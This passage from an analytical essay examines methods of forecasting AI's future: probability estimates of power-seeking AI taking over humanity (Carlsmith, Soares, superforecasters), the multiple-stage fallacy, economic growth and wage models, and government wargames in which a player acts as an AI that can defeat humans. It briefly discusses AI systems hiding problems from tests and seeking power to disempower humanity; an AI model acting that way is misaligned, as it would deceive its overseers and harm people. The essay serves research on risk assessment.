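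Probabilities that total 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens to Canada, but it is harder to establish whether the exercise made forecasts less accurate. Econlib reports that it did, because experts raised their probabilities for events that never occurred, while LeCompte describes the evidence as limited. Two countries provide few outcomes to score, and an event with a 30 per cent chance usually does not happen. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts of up to 25 years that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders. The paper also considered hypothetical changes to history, which showed how much such results can depend on a few events. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired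 the bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war before that year would have eliminated it.

Both AI scenario sets described earlier relied on panels of specialists who spent months imagining large changes. If Tetlock's results carry over, this work would distort specialists' sense of what is likely more than other people's. Leaving out the probabilities hides any such distortion but does not remove it.

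### Does scenario work improve decisions?

Scenario exercises had one clear benefit in Tetlock's research. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as better than they were, and LeCompte reports that exercises about how things had looked at the time moved their memories partway back towards what they had predicted. When experts imagined alternative histories instead, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 per cent.

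Training may reduce that problem. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a forecasting project that gave participants less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases. It also taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent, the rule that Tetlock's experts had broken. Collins calls the training a rare exception because attempts to train people out of their biases have usually had weak results. This judgement covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the scenario training contributed.

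More accurate forecasts do not guarantee better decisions. The Australian companies that credited their climate scenarios with a change of policy may have been about to make that change anyway, and we can't tell without a comparison group. The game with the coloured die is better evidence that a misleading impression can affect what people do, because students acted on it with money at stake. But betting on a die is very different from deciding where to build a power station.

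### From short stories to AI storylines

None of these experiments used a storyline about AI, so applying them to works such as *AI 2027* is an inference. It seems fairly safe, though, to infer that statistical training gives most readers of such a storyline little protection. They see it without a plain statement of the outcome beside it, as the Istanbul forecasters saw the invasion of Poland. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, training helped mainly when people could compare the detailed and plain statements directly.

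Other differences could weaken the effect or even reverse it. A storyline of many pages gives readers more chances to notice a detail that does not fit, and one implausible character may make them doubt the rest. Readers with firm views about AI may resist the storyline, like Tetlock's hedgehogs or the NASA managers who threw out the scenarios about commercial spaceflight. The subject is also less familiar than heart attacks, so someone who has never considered how job losses could affect tax revenue may have good reason to change an estimate after reading about it.

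Researchers could separate these possibilities with three groups of readers. The first would see only a statement that a government takes legal control of a leading AI company by 2032. The second would also read the five-driver storyline that ends in this takeover. The third would read all of this plus an equally detailed storyline in which parliament reforms taxes and the companies stay private. All three groups would then estimate the probability of the takeover. If the second group's estimate were much higher than the first's, but the third's were not, the most likely explanation would be that the second group was persuaded because it saw only one outcome described in detail.

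## Expert estimates that multiply stages

Readers tend to overestimate how likely a detailed story is when its parts fit together. A forecaster can try to avoid this by splitting the story into stages, estimating the chance of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. Critics say that forecasters who do this often end up with numbers that are far too low. Much of the argument concerns two estimates about AI, one of about 5 per cent and one of 0.4 per cent.

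### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He considered only systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make plans to pursue objectives, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. His argument has six premises, and he assigned each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

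Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave his own quick estimates in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, answered the same questions.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% | 80% |
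| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some of the dangerous ones seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 100% | 40% |
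| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith left a 20 per cent chance that there would be no strong incentives because collections of specialised programs might do the work just as well. He was least sure about the third premise. He thought a perfectly safe system would be very difficult to build, but companies would have reasons not to release a dangerous one, and tests would reveal many problems unless the system hid them. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but he also expected the less responsible developers to take risks and pressure the others to follow. He gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still a long way from the end of human control.

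Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. With his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, from the 2021 figure of 5 per cent that people still quote. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had reconsidered.

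### Why Soares arrived at 77 per cent

Carlsmith also condensed his argument into three premises: that the systems become feasible (65 per cent), that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35 per cent), and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is 4.6 per cent. Soares gave the same premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent.

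Replacing Carlsmith's figures with Soares's one at a time raises the total from 4.6 to 6 per cent for feasibility, to 12 per cent for the difficulty of safety, and to 22 per cent for catastrophe. Their disagreement about when AI will arrive, which people argue about most, therefore contributes least to the gap between their estimates.

Most of the gap comes from what each man expected developers and governments to do. Carlsmith thought that a serious accident could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban, which would prevent later and worse accidents. Soares doubted that there would be such an accident, because he thought few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If there was one, he expected the world to fail to act on it. He argued that the coronavirus pandemic had done some $10 trillion of damage, and governments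 had still not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked a strong reaction.

They also differed about how developers would decide whether to release a system. Soares imagined a team that knowingly releases an unsafe system because a foreign state has a copy and is already using it more recklessly. Carlsmith found this easy to imagine. But he thought that if the head of an AI company saw a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, the company would do much more than retrain it until the plans stopped appearing.

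Carlsmith partly conceded the point about his fifth probability. He had been considering raising it, because the futures in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the ones in which it can also take over. Listing the premises helped him and Soares find this disagreement, though they could have argued about it without multiplying the probabilities.

### Ten conditions and 0.4 per cent

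In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions for transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). By "transformative" they meant AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043, under a similarly demanding definition, between about 10 and 45 per cent. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Both thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, so they were not sceptical about AI in general.

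The table gives their estimates and two more optimistic versions. One adds ten percentage points to the probability of each condition, capped at 99 per cent. The other halves each condition's chance of failure.

| Condition, to be met by 2043 | Original | Ten points higher | Half the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% | 50% | 70% |
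| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 26% | 58% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% | 56% | 73% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 99% | 95% |
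| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 99% | 97.5% |
| Product | 0.4% | 2.2% | 12.1% |

Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each condition makes the total more than five times as high, and halving each condition's chance of failure makes it thirty times as high. Small errors in the same direction can therefore change the total greatly. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers would struggle to get above 10 per cent, and to do so a reader has to be much more optimistic than they were about nearly every condition. Ten equal factors multiply to 10 per cent only if each is about 79 per cent, and to 45 per cent only if each is about 92 per cent.

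The probabilities of the five technical and industrial conditions multiply to 1.1 per cent, and those of the five political and economic ones to 38 per cent. Without regulation, war, pandemic or depression, the estimate would still be close to 1 per cent.

The lowest factor is cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the computing power of the human brain and assumed an 80 per cent chance that AGI would need between 1/10,000 and 10,000 times that amount. They judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve by a factor of 100 at most. Better software would have to close the remaining gap, a factor of about 1,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's computing power or less is about 17 per cent, close to their estimate of 16 per cent.

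They supported their doubts about software with examples from 2023 and earlier. One walking robot still tripped on flat ground, engineers had spent a decade failing to make a simulated worm with 302 neurons crawl, and car makers had repeatedly promised self-driving cars. AI has advanced a good deal since then, and the Government Office for Science reported that it now speeds up key parts of its developers' own work. This is a reason to raise the probability of the first condition and perhaps the second, but it is much weaker evidence about robots, chip factories and power stations.

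If progress up to late 2026 has made both software conditions certain, the total rises only to 1.7 per cent. Also raising the chance of meeting the cost condition to 50 per cent brings it to 5.2 per cent. Anyone who thinks the original estimate is badly wrong has to disagree about hardware, robots or politics as well.

Progress also matters because all ten conditions share a deadline. If researchers find the algorithms in 2028, engineers have fifteen years to make them cheap to run, but if the discovery comes in 2041, they have only two. The 16 per cent has to be an average over all the possible discovery dates, so an early discovery would be a good reason to raise it.

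### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, in an article that listed six stages at which his campaign could fail. Six stages with a 50 per cent chance each multiply to 1.6 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at MIRI, used the article to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. (His earlier name for it was the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy".)

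Yudkowsky described three mistakes that tend to occur together. First, the forecaster does not update enough on the earlier stages when judging the later ones. Second, the forecaster avoids probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, so each added stage lowers the total. Third, the forecaster ignores other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages. Yudkowsky considered the first mistake the most important. In a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he guessed that Silver had pictured the later primaries as they looked in 2015 rather than as they would look after Trump had won several contests. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance of the nomination, whereas two remaining stages at 50 per cent each would have implied 25 per cent.

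Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith. He argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will choose probabilities around 50 per cent, so the answer will tend towards 1 in 64 (about 1.5 per cent) with six stages and 1 in 8 (12.5 per cent) with three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares thought that if the first few surprising stages happened, all the stages probably had a common cause. The later probabilities should then be so high that adding more stages hardly changes the result.

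Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on a list of conditions. He offered a reversed example, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), making AI safe is fairly easy (75 per cent), and researchers work on the problem seriously and competently (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. These were not his own estimates, but they show how the same moderate uncertainty about each condition can produce an alarming answer. Carlsmith pointed out that the example has its own gap, since humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

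### Is it a fallacy?

The multiplication is correct because it only applies the chain rule. A critic has to show that some of the probabilities are wrong, or that the outcome can occur without some of the stages.

Both estimates also come with a defence against the charge. Carlsmith wrote every premise as a conditional, listed the biases that worried Yudkowsky, and warned that his result was a lower bound. He added that a short argument can hide conditions, just as a long one can exaggerate them. In his replies to Soares, he argued that some claims really are conjunctive and call for multiplication, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought "AI arrives", "safety is a problem" and "we fail to solve it" were separate enough that using three premises was hardly padding.

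Carlsmith looked for common causes. He suggested a very fast increase in AI capability, general incompetence in how society responds, and the possibility that Yudkowsky might be right about AI. This last possibility would link a forecaster's errors rather than events in the world, since the difficulty of making AI safe does not depend on when it arrives. If the first two premises turn out as Yudkowsky expected, a forecaster who trusted him too little has reason to trust him more on the third premise.

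The reviewers' estimates are evidence against the strongest version of Soares's argument. If six stages forced everyone towards 1.5 per cent, people who used Carlsmith's premises would have reached similar estimates, but Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-writer of *AI 2027*, arrived at 65 per cent and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.00002 per cent. The format may still have pulled less confident reviewers towards the middle.

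Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but concluded that they had neither missed other routes nor failed to condition their estimates. The first conclusion is fairly convincing, because most of their conditions follow from the definition of transformative AGI. AI that does nearly all physical work needs robots, and a war that "derails" progress is one that prevents the outcome. As for conditioning, they rated the growth of chip and power production much more likely in a world on its way to transformative AGI than in general.

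For some drivers, conditioning on earlier stages lowered the forecasters' estimates. They expected governments to regulate more heavily once computers could do people's jobs, and they thought a country such as Russia might start a war if it saw that an American AGI was about to destroy its exports and military power. When AI progress provokes governments in these ways, earlier stages can make later ones harder. Critics of multiplied stages usually assume that success at one stage makes the next more likely, and a forecaster who raised every later probability on that assumption would miss this effect.

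Cost is a more doubtful case. Researchers can only test algorithms on computers they can afford, so if they have found the algorithms for AGI, it probably needs less computing power than one would have guessed beforehand. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders centre their range on the human brain, with no visible allowance for this. Moving the centre down by a factor of 100 would raise the chance of closing the gap from 17 to 37 per cent and more than double the final estimate. It would also make the chip condition easier to meet, because AGI would need fewer chips, but the final estimate would still be below 10 per cent.

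### An argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

About ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy, Harms, a researcher at MIRI, took up the charge again in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was answering Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger listed five ways in which humanity might escape a takeover by AI:

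- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 per cent)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70 per cent)
- better methods make them safe (70 per cent)
- a near miss leads the world to shut them down (60 per cent)
- they are unable to defeat humanity (20 per cent)

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 per cent. The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because at each step he had explicitly assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. He also thought Silver's case was different, because a candidate who has passed three stages will probably pass the rest, while AI that is dangerous and has given no warning may still fail to kill everyone.

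Harms replied that saying "I am conditioning" does not show that someone has done it, and accused the blogger of all three mistakes. The blogger had defended his uncertainty by taking an "outside view" of each step, based on a general sense of how often such claims turn out to be true. Harms answered with an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI every year for a century. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99 per cent. The same estimate for every year implies a 63 per cent chance of disaster over the century. Harms also named routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as a single hostile system among many safe ones, or a gradual loss of control without any takeover. The blogger had counted deliberate misuse separately, at 8 per cent.

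The second and third stages are the best place to look for a mistake. If ordinary training has failed, making AI safe is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are less likely to work too. The blogger gave ordinary training and better methods a 70 per cent chance each. His figure for better methods may already allow for this link, if he would otherwise have said 90 per cent. If it doesn't, and the right figures are 50 per cent for better methods and 40 per cent for a shutdown, the risk would be 6.5 per cent instead of 2.6.

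### How to detect the error

To show that a forecaster committed the fallacy, critics need evidence about how the forecaster reached the number. A low estimate is not evidence of the fallacy, and neither is one surprising event. Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so Silver's number could have been reasonable in August 2015 even though Trump won.

One way to test for the fallacy is to ask for the same probability in two ways. Soares tried this on himself and got 77 per cent with three stages but 69 per cent with six, and he blamed the gap on the fallacy. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1 per cent. Only part of that difference may be error, because a group's medians for each stage need not multiply to its median for the whole. Carlsmith's two versions give similar results, 5.1 and 4.6 per cent, but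 he deliberately made them consistent. A more informative test would randomly assign forecasters to two groups and split the same argument into three premises for one group and six for the other. Consistently lower answers from the second group would show that the number of stages affected the result, but not which group was closer to the truth. Listing more ways to fail could also lower the answer, because experiments have found that people judge an event more probable when it is broken down into specific possibilities.

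Forecasters can also state the probability of a later stage both with and without the earlier ones. If they say that two stages share a cause but give the same number either way, they have not conditioned the later stage on the earlier one. To check for missing routes, they can estimate how likely the outcome is when a given premise is false. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points for such routes, which would make them at most about a third of the total risk. Soares would have to name likelier routes to show that the omission matters much.

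As stages come true or fail, people can compare a forecaster's later estimates with the earlier ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16 per cent chance that AGI's cost would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming researchers had invented the algorithms for it and a way for it to learn faster than humans. If they later raised that figure sharply just because the algorithms existed, they would not have conditioned fully on that stage in 2023. Raising it because the algorithms had come early or chips had become unexpectedly cheap would only be a response to news.

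## Simulations of economies, populations and rival governments

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of successive stages have to judge by intuition how much one stage affects the next. Economists write such effects as equations, so a reader can change one assumption and calculate how the rest of the model changes. Several of their models now cover AI, growth and wages, but none includes a government that reacts to events. Researchers study those reactions by running games in which people play ministers, presidents' advisers and AI companies.

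### When one input holds back the rest

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For a taxi firm, drivers and self-driving software are substitutes, while cars and fuel are complements. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if the inputs work only in fixed proportions and infinite if one can fully replace the other.

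Suppose an economy makes its output Y from AI work X and human work L:

Y = (½ × X^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. AI work then rises 100-fold, while human work stays at 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the rise | Output with unlimited AI work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.61 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
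| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5/1), or 1.98. Almost all of the denominator comes from human work, so adding more AI work would barely raise output. Jones and Tonetti call such scarce inputs weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do great harm. In the example, cutting one input to a hundredth of its original level would cut output by 98 per cent. If the inputs were perfect substitutes, output would fall by only about half.

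Automating new tasks raises output much more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. They call their numbers preliminary, and they identified the automated tasks by querying ChatGPT, which they describe as "heroic".

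The tasks AI cannot do can limit how much output grows. Suppose an economy has many kinds of task, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, and AI can do unlimited amounts of a share f of them. If the workers it displaces stop working, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − f) times its original level. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the limit is 1/(1 − f)². When AI does half the tasks, the limits are 2 and 4 times the original output. When it does 90 per cent, they are 10 and 100 times.

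### From computing power to growth

In *GATE* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI describes a simulation of the world economy with three linked parts. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, with better algorithms counted as extra computing power. More computing power lets AI automate more tasks. Within a set range, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI model adds the same share of tasks to those AI can do. AI and people produce output using capital and natural resources, and part of that output pays for more chips. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment to give a typical household the best path of consumption over time.

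In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, even though their model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, about 0.61, makes human work a serious bottleneck. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions that slow growth: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With all three, when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, growth was still 12 per cent, about the highest rate that East Asian economies reached in the twentieth century.

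Potlogea and Ho do not take the dates literally. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI likewise recommends treating the results as a qualitative description of how AI and the economy affect each other.

Investment is the least convincing part. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. With the brakes on research and investors' confidence, initial spending was still about 15 per cent. Much of the early growth in the simulation depends on this spending, which never happened. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap between simulated and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They admit that investors may instead know something the model leaves out, and that explanation deserves more weight.

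The results with brakes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Even when the simulated investors fear that automation will stall, its actual path in the model always leads to full automation. GATE therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a stall is.

Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs or tax hardware, but the model does not simulate politics itself. If job losses would alarm voters and lead a government to impose a cap, the user has to add that offsetting response. GATE also has no competing developers and does not calculate wages. It has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, so users can disagree about many of the inputs it does cover.

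### Why wages can fall while output grows

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model that does include wages. Automation has two opposite effects in it. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work people still do, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Investment in machines helps workers by making people scarce relative to machines again. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, output before any collapse in wages is

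Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L),

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. At the start Φ is 61 per cent, K is 4.6 and L is 1. Suppose Φ rises to 70 per cent before anyone has built more machines. Output then rises by 19 per cent, but the wage, which is what one more worker would add to output, falls by 17 per cent. To keep the wage unchanged, the stock of machines would have to grow by about 20 per cent in the meantime.

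If automation gets too far ahead of investment, there are not enough machines for all the tasks they could do. People do the rest of those tasks and compete directly with the machines, so they earn only what it costs to use a machine for the same work, a little over a third of the starting wage. With the initial stock of machines, this happens once machines can do 82 per cent of tasks.

Korinek and Suh simulated four futures:

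| Scenario | What they assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years and growth takes off sooner |
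| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a shortage of land or minerals hurt workers. When they added a fixed resource that earns 10 per cent of income to their "business as usual" scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years instead of rising forever. The shortage discouraged investment in machines, while automation continued at its old pace because Korinek and Suh had assumed it would. If the scarce resource were a mineral that chipmakers need, the shortage might slow automation as well, and workers could keep their advantage for longer.

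Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. With enough reserved jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation can also help workers, but it reduces output by a growing amount. The modeller makes these choices in advance, though, and the model has no voters who demand them after wages collapse. The household that loses its wages also owns the machines, so job losses cannot cause a slump in demand.

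### What ageing does to automation

In the five-driver storyline, employers automate because they cannot replace retiring workers. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) tested a similar link with data on industrial robots in many countries from 1993 to 2014. It measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to those between 21 and 55. A rise 10 percentage points larger was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, a large effect given that the average increase was 3. Ageing alone explained about 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption.

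Robot adoption could itself cause ageing if, for example, countries with many robots attracted fewer young immigrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the ageing predicted by past birth rates, which later robots cannot have affected, and found a similar effect. They estimate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the two countries had aged at the same rate.

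This evidence is much better than what most storylines have for any of their links, but it covers factories. Middle-aged people do most manual production work, so when they become scarce, manufacturers have more reason to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such effect on the use of computers. In their model, older workers move into service and support jobs, so an ageing workforce has relatively more people whom office software might replace. Ageing could then weaken the incentive to automate offices, at least until those workers retire. A storyline in which retirements speed up the use of AI in accountancy therefore needs separate evidence.

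### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Population also affects how quickly people invent things. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, according to United Nations figures that Jones (2022) cites in *The End of Economic Growth?*, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. Jones asks what happens if the whole world follows. In his model,

growth rate of ideas = α × N^λ × A^(−β),

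where N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas, and α, λ and β are positive constants. More people find more ideas, but each proportional improvement becomes harder as the stock grows. A shrinking population therefore produces fewer and fewer ideas. If productivity starts out growing by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, income per person eventually levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

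This happens slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 3, one of the pairs of values Jones uses, productivity growth after a decade would be 0.70 per cent a year, compared with 0.77 per cent if the population had stayed the same size. A storyline that ends in 2035 can leave out this difference, whereas ageing had a visible effect on factories within two decades.

Jones notes that AI could keep living standards growing by helping to produce ideas, but he does not model this. Korinek and Suh model it in their extension on automated research. Suppose research effort is proportional to AI^a × N^(1−a), where N is the population and a is the weight of AI. If the amount of AI grows by 3 per cent a year while the population shrinks by 1 per cent, research effort grows as long as 3a is greater than 1 − a, which means a must be above 25 per cent.

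That calculation assumes that AI keeps growing. A shrinking workforce also produces less output to invest in machines, so the condition is much stricter if the economy has to fund its own AI. Under Korinek and Suh's assumptions, growth can become self-reinforcing only if a is greater than β × (1 − b), where b is the weight of machines in ordinary production. With a β of 3 and equal weights in research and production, machines need a weight of more than 75 per cent in both. Even then, growth has to start fast enough to outpace the loss of people. Below 75 per cent, AI only delays the stagnation.

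Both calculations assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research tasks. If it is 0.5, unlimited AI cannot raise research effort above N/(1 − f)², where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The number of people therefore matters until AI can do every research task. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, it halves in about 69 years, and AI's share of research tasks would have to rise from 50 to 65 per cent over that time to keep the ceiling constant. Even with constant research effort, growth would slow because ideas keep getting harder to find.

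### The Lucas critique

All these models take some of their numbers from past data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past correlations are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose firms have always automated a little less after taxes on machinery rose. If a government now announced a large automation tax starting in 2031, automation could still speed up for several years, because firms that expected the tax would have a reason to buy machines before it began. An economist relying on the past correlation might instead predict that automation would slow from the start.

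New technology can break a correlation too. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages and output rise together at first, but then wages collapse while output keeps growing.

Lucas wanted economists to model the decisions behind a correlation, since people's aims may stay the same when their circumstances change. GATE does this for investment, which responds to the expected returns from automation. However, it keeps the elasticity of substitution between tasks constant, although *GATE* acknowledges that the ways AI and human work complement each other will probably change over time.

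Jones and Tonetti run their model twice to allow for a possible regime break. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If there is a "break with the past" and the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, the model gives infinite income around 2060. Income cannot be infinite, so this result means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. Weak links hold back output in both versions, as they do in GATE. The results differ mostly because of how quickly machines are assumed to learn new tasks, and past data cannot settle that if AI changes the pace.

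### People playing governments

A government's reaction is harder to model with equations than a firm's investment, because it may depend on a rival's bluff or a minister's mistake. In a role-play exercise, people decide how governments react, and facilitators describe the consequences.

Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running exercises about AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Over 43 games in four years, almost 200 hours of play, its facilitators found that racing tended to destabilise the simulated world, that players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them hold, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Its designers also made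 an online version but told Axios that they learn more from in-person games.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, ran about 25 exercises while preparing that storyline. In its games, somebody plays the AI, with goals drawn at random from a range that includes both safe and dangerous ones. In one game, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried and competent government, the other players acted much as the organisers would expect, and the AIs won easily. One participant thought this was partly because China had much less leverage than the United States.

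RAND, the institute where Kahn first used scenarios, concentrates on a single government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They face an acute crisis that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, the players diagnose the problem, discuss options from their staffs and recommend a response. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations across all its scenarios, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

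RAND's game starts every group from the same crisis, so an analyst can compare how they handle the same decision. Intelligence Rising is better for finding chains of reactions that nobody planned, because the race develops as the teams respond to one another.

A game can reveal a missing link in a storyline. Suppose a group plays the cabinet of the bankrupt government in the five-driver storyline. The finance minister might refuse to seize the AI companies because the state would have to take over their debts, and propose a tax on their computing power instead. The storyline's author now has an offsetting response to consider, and a reason somebody might choose it. Games can also reveal problems with timing, for example if a committee is still arguing about who caused one crisis when the next one arrives. Unlike an author, who knows how the story ends, players have to act on what their role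 would know.

The share of games that end in a given outcome shows, at most, how likely that outcome is in the circumstances the designers chose. Suppose 40 games begin with a crisis, and players seize the AI companies in 30 of them. If the games were perfectly realistic, they would imply a 75 per cent chance of a seizure if such a crisis occurred. If the crisis itself has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of a crisis followed by a seizure would be only 7.5 per cent.

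The two AI Futures games show how much the set-up matters. Suppose an organiser ran each version 20 times, and one version always ended in a human victory while the other never did. Humans would win half of the games. With 30 runs of one version and 10 of the other, they would win 75 or 25 per cent, so the figure depends on how often the organiser runs each version. The organisers also set the chance that the AI has dangerous goals, because they choose the range of goals from which the player draws.

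The players are also not the people who would make the real decisions, and a participant who approves a cyberattack does not have to live with the consequences. Squeezing years into a few hours may make governments seem quicker and bolder than they are, because a team that spent the whole game waiting for a legal opinion would have little to do. Repeating the game does not remove these distortions, because they affect every run.

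The small number of groups also limits what these exercises can show. Even if all four groups in a RAND-style exercise recommended the same response, only half of all similar groups might do so, because four groups would then all recommend it by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

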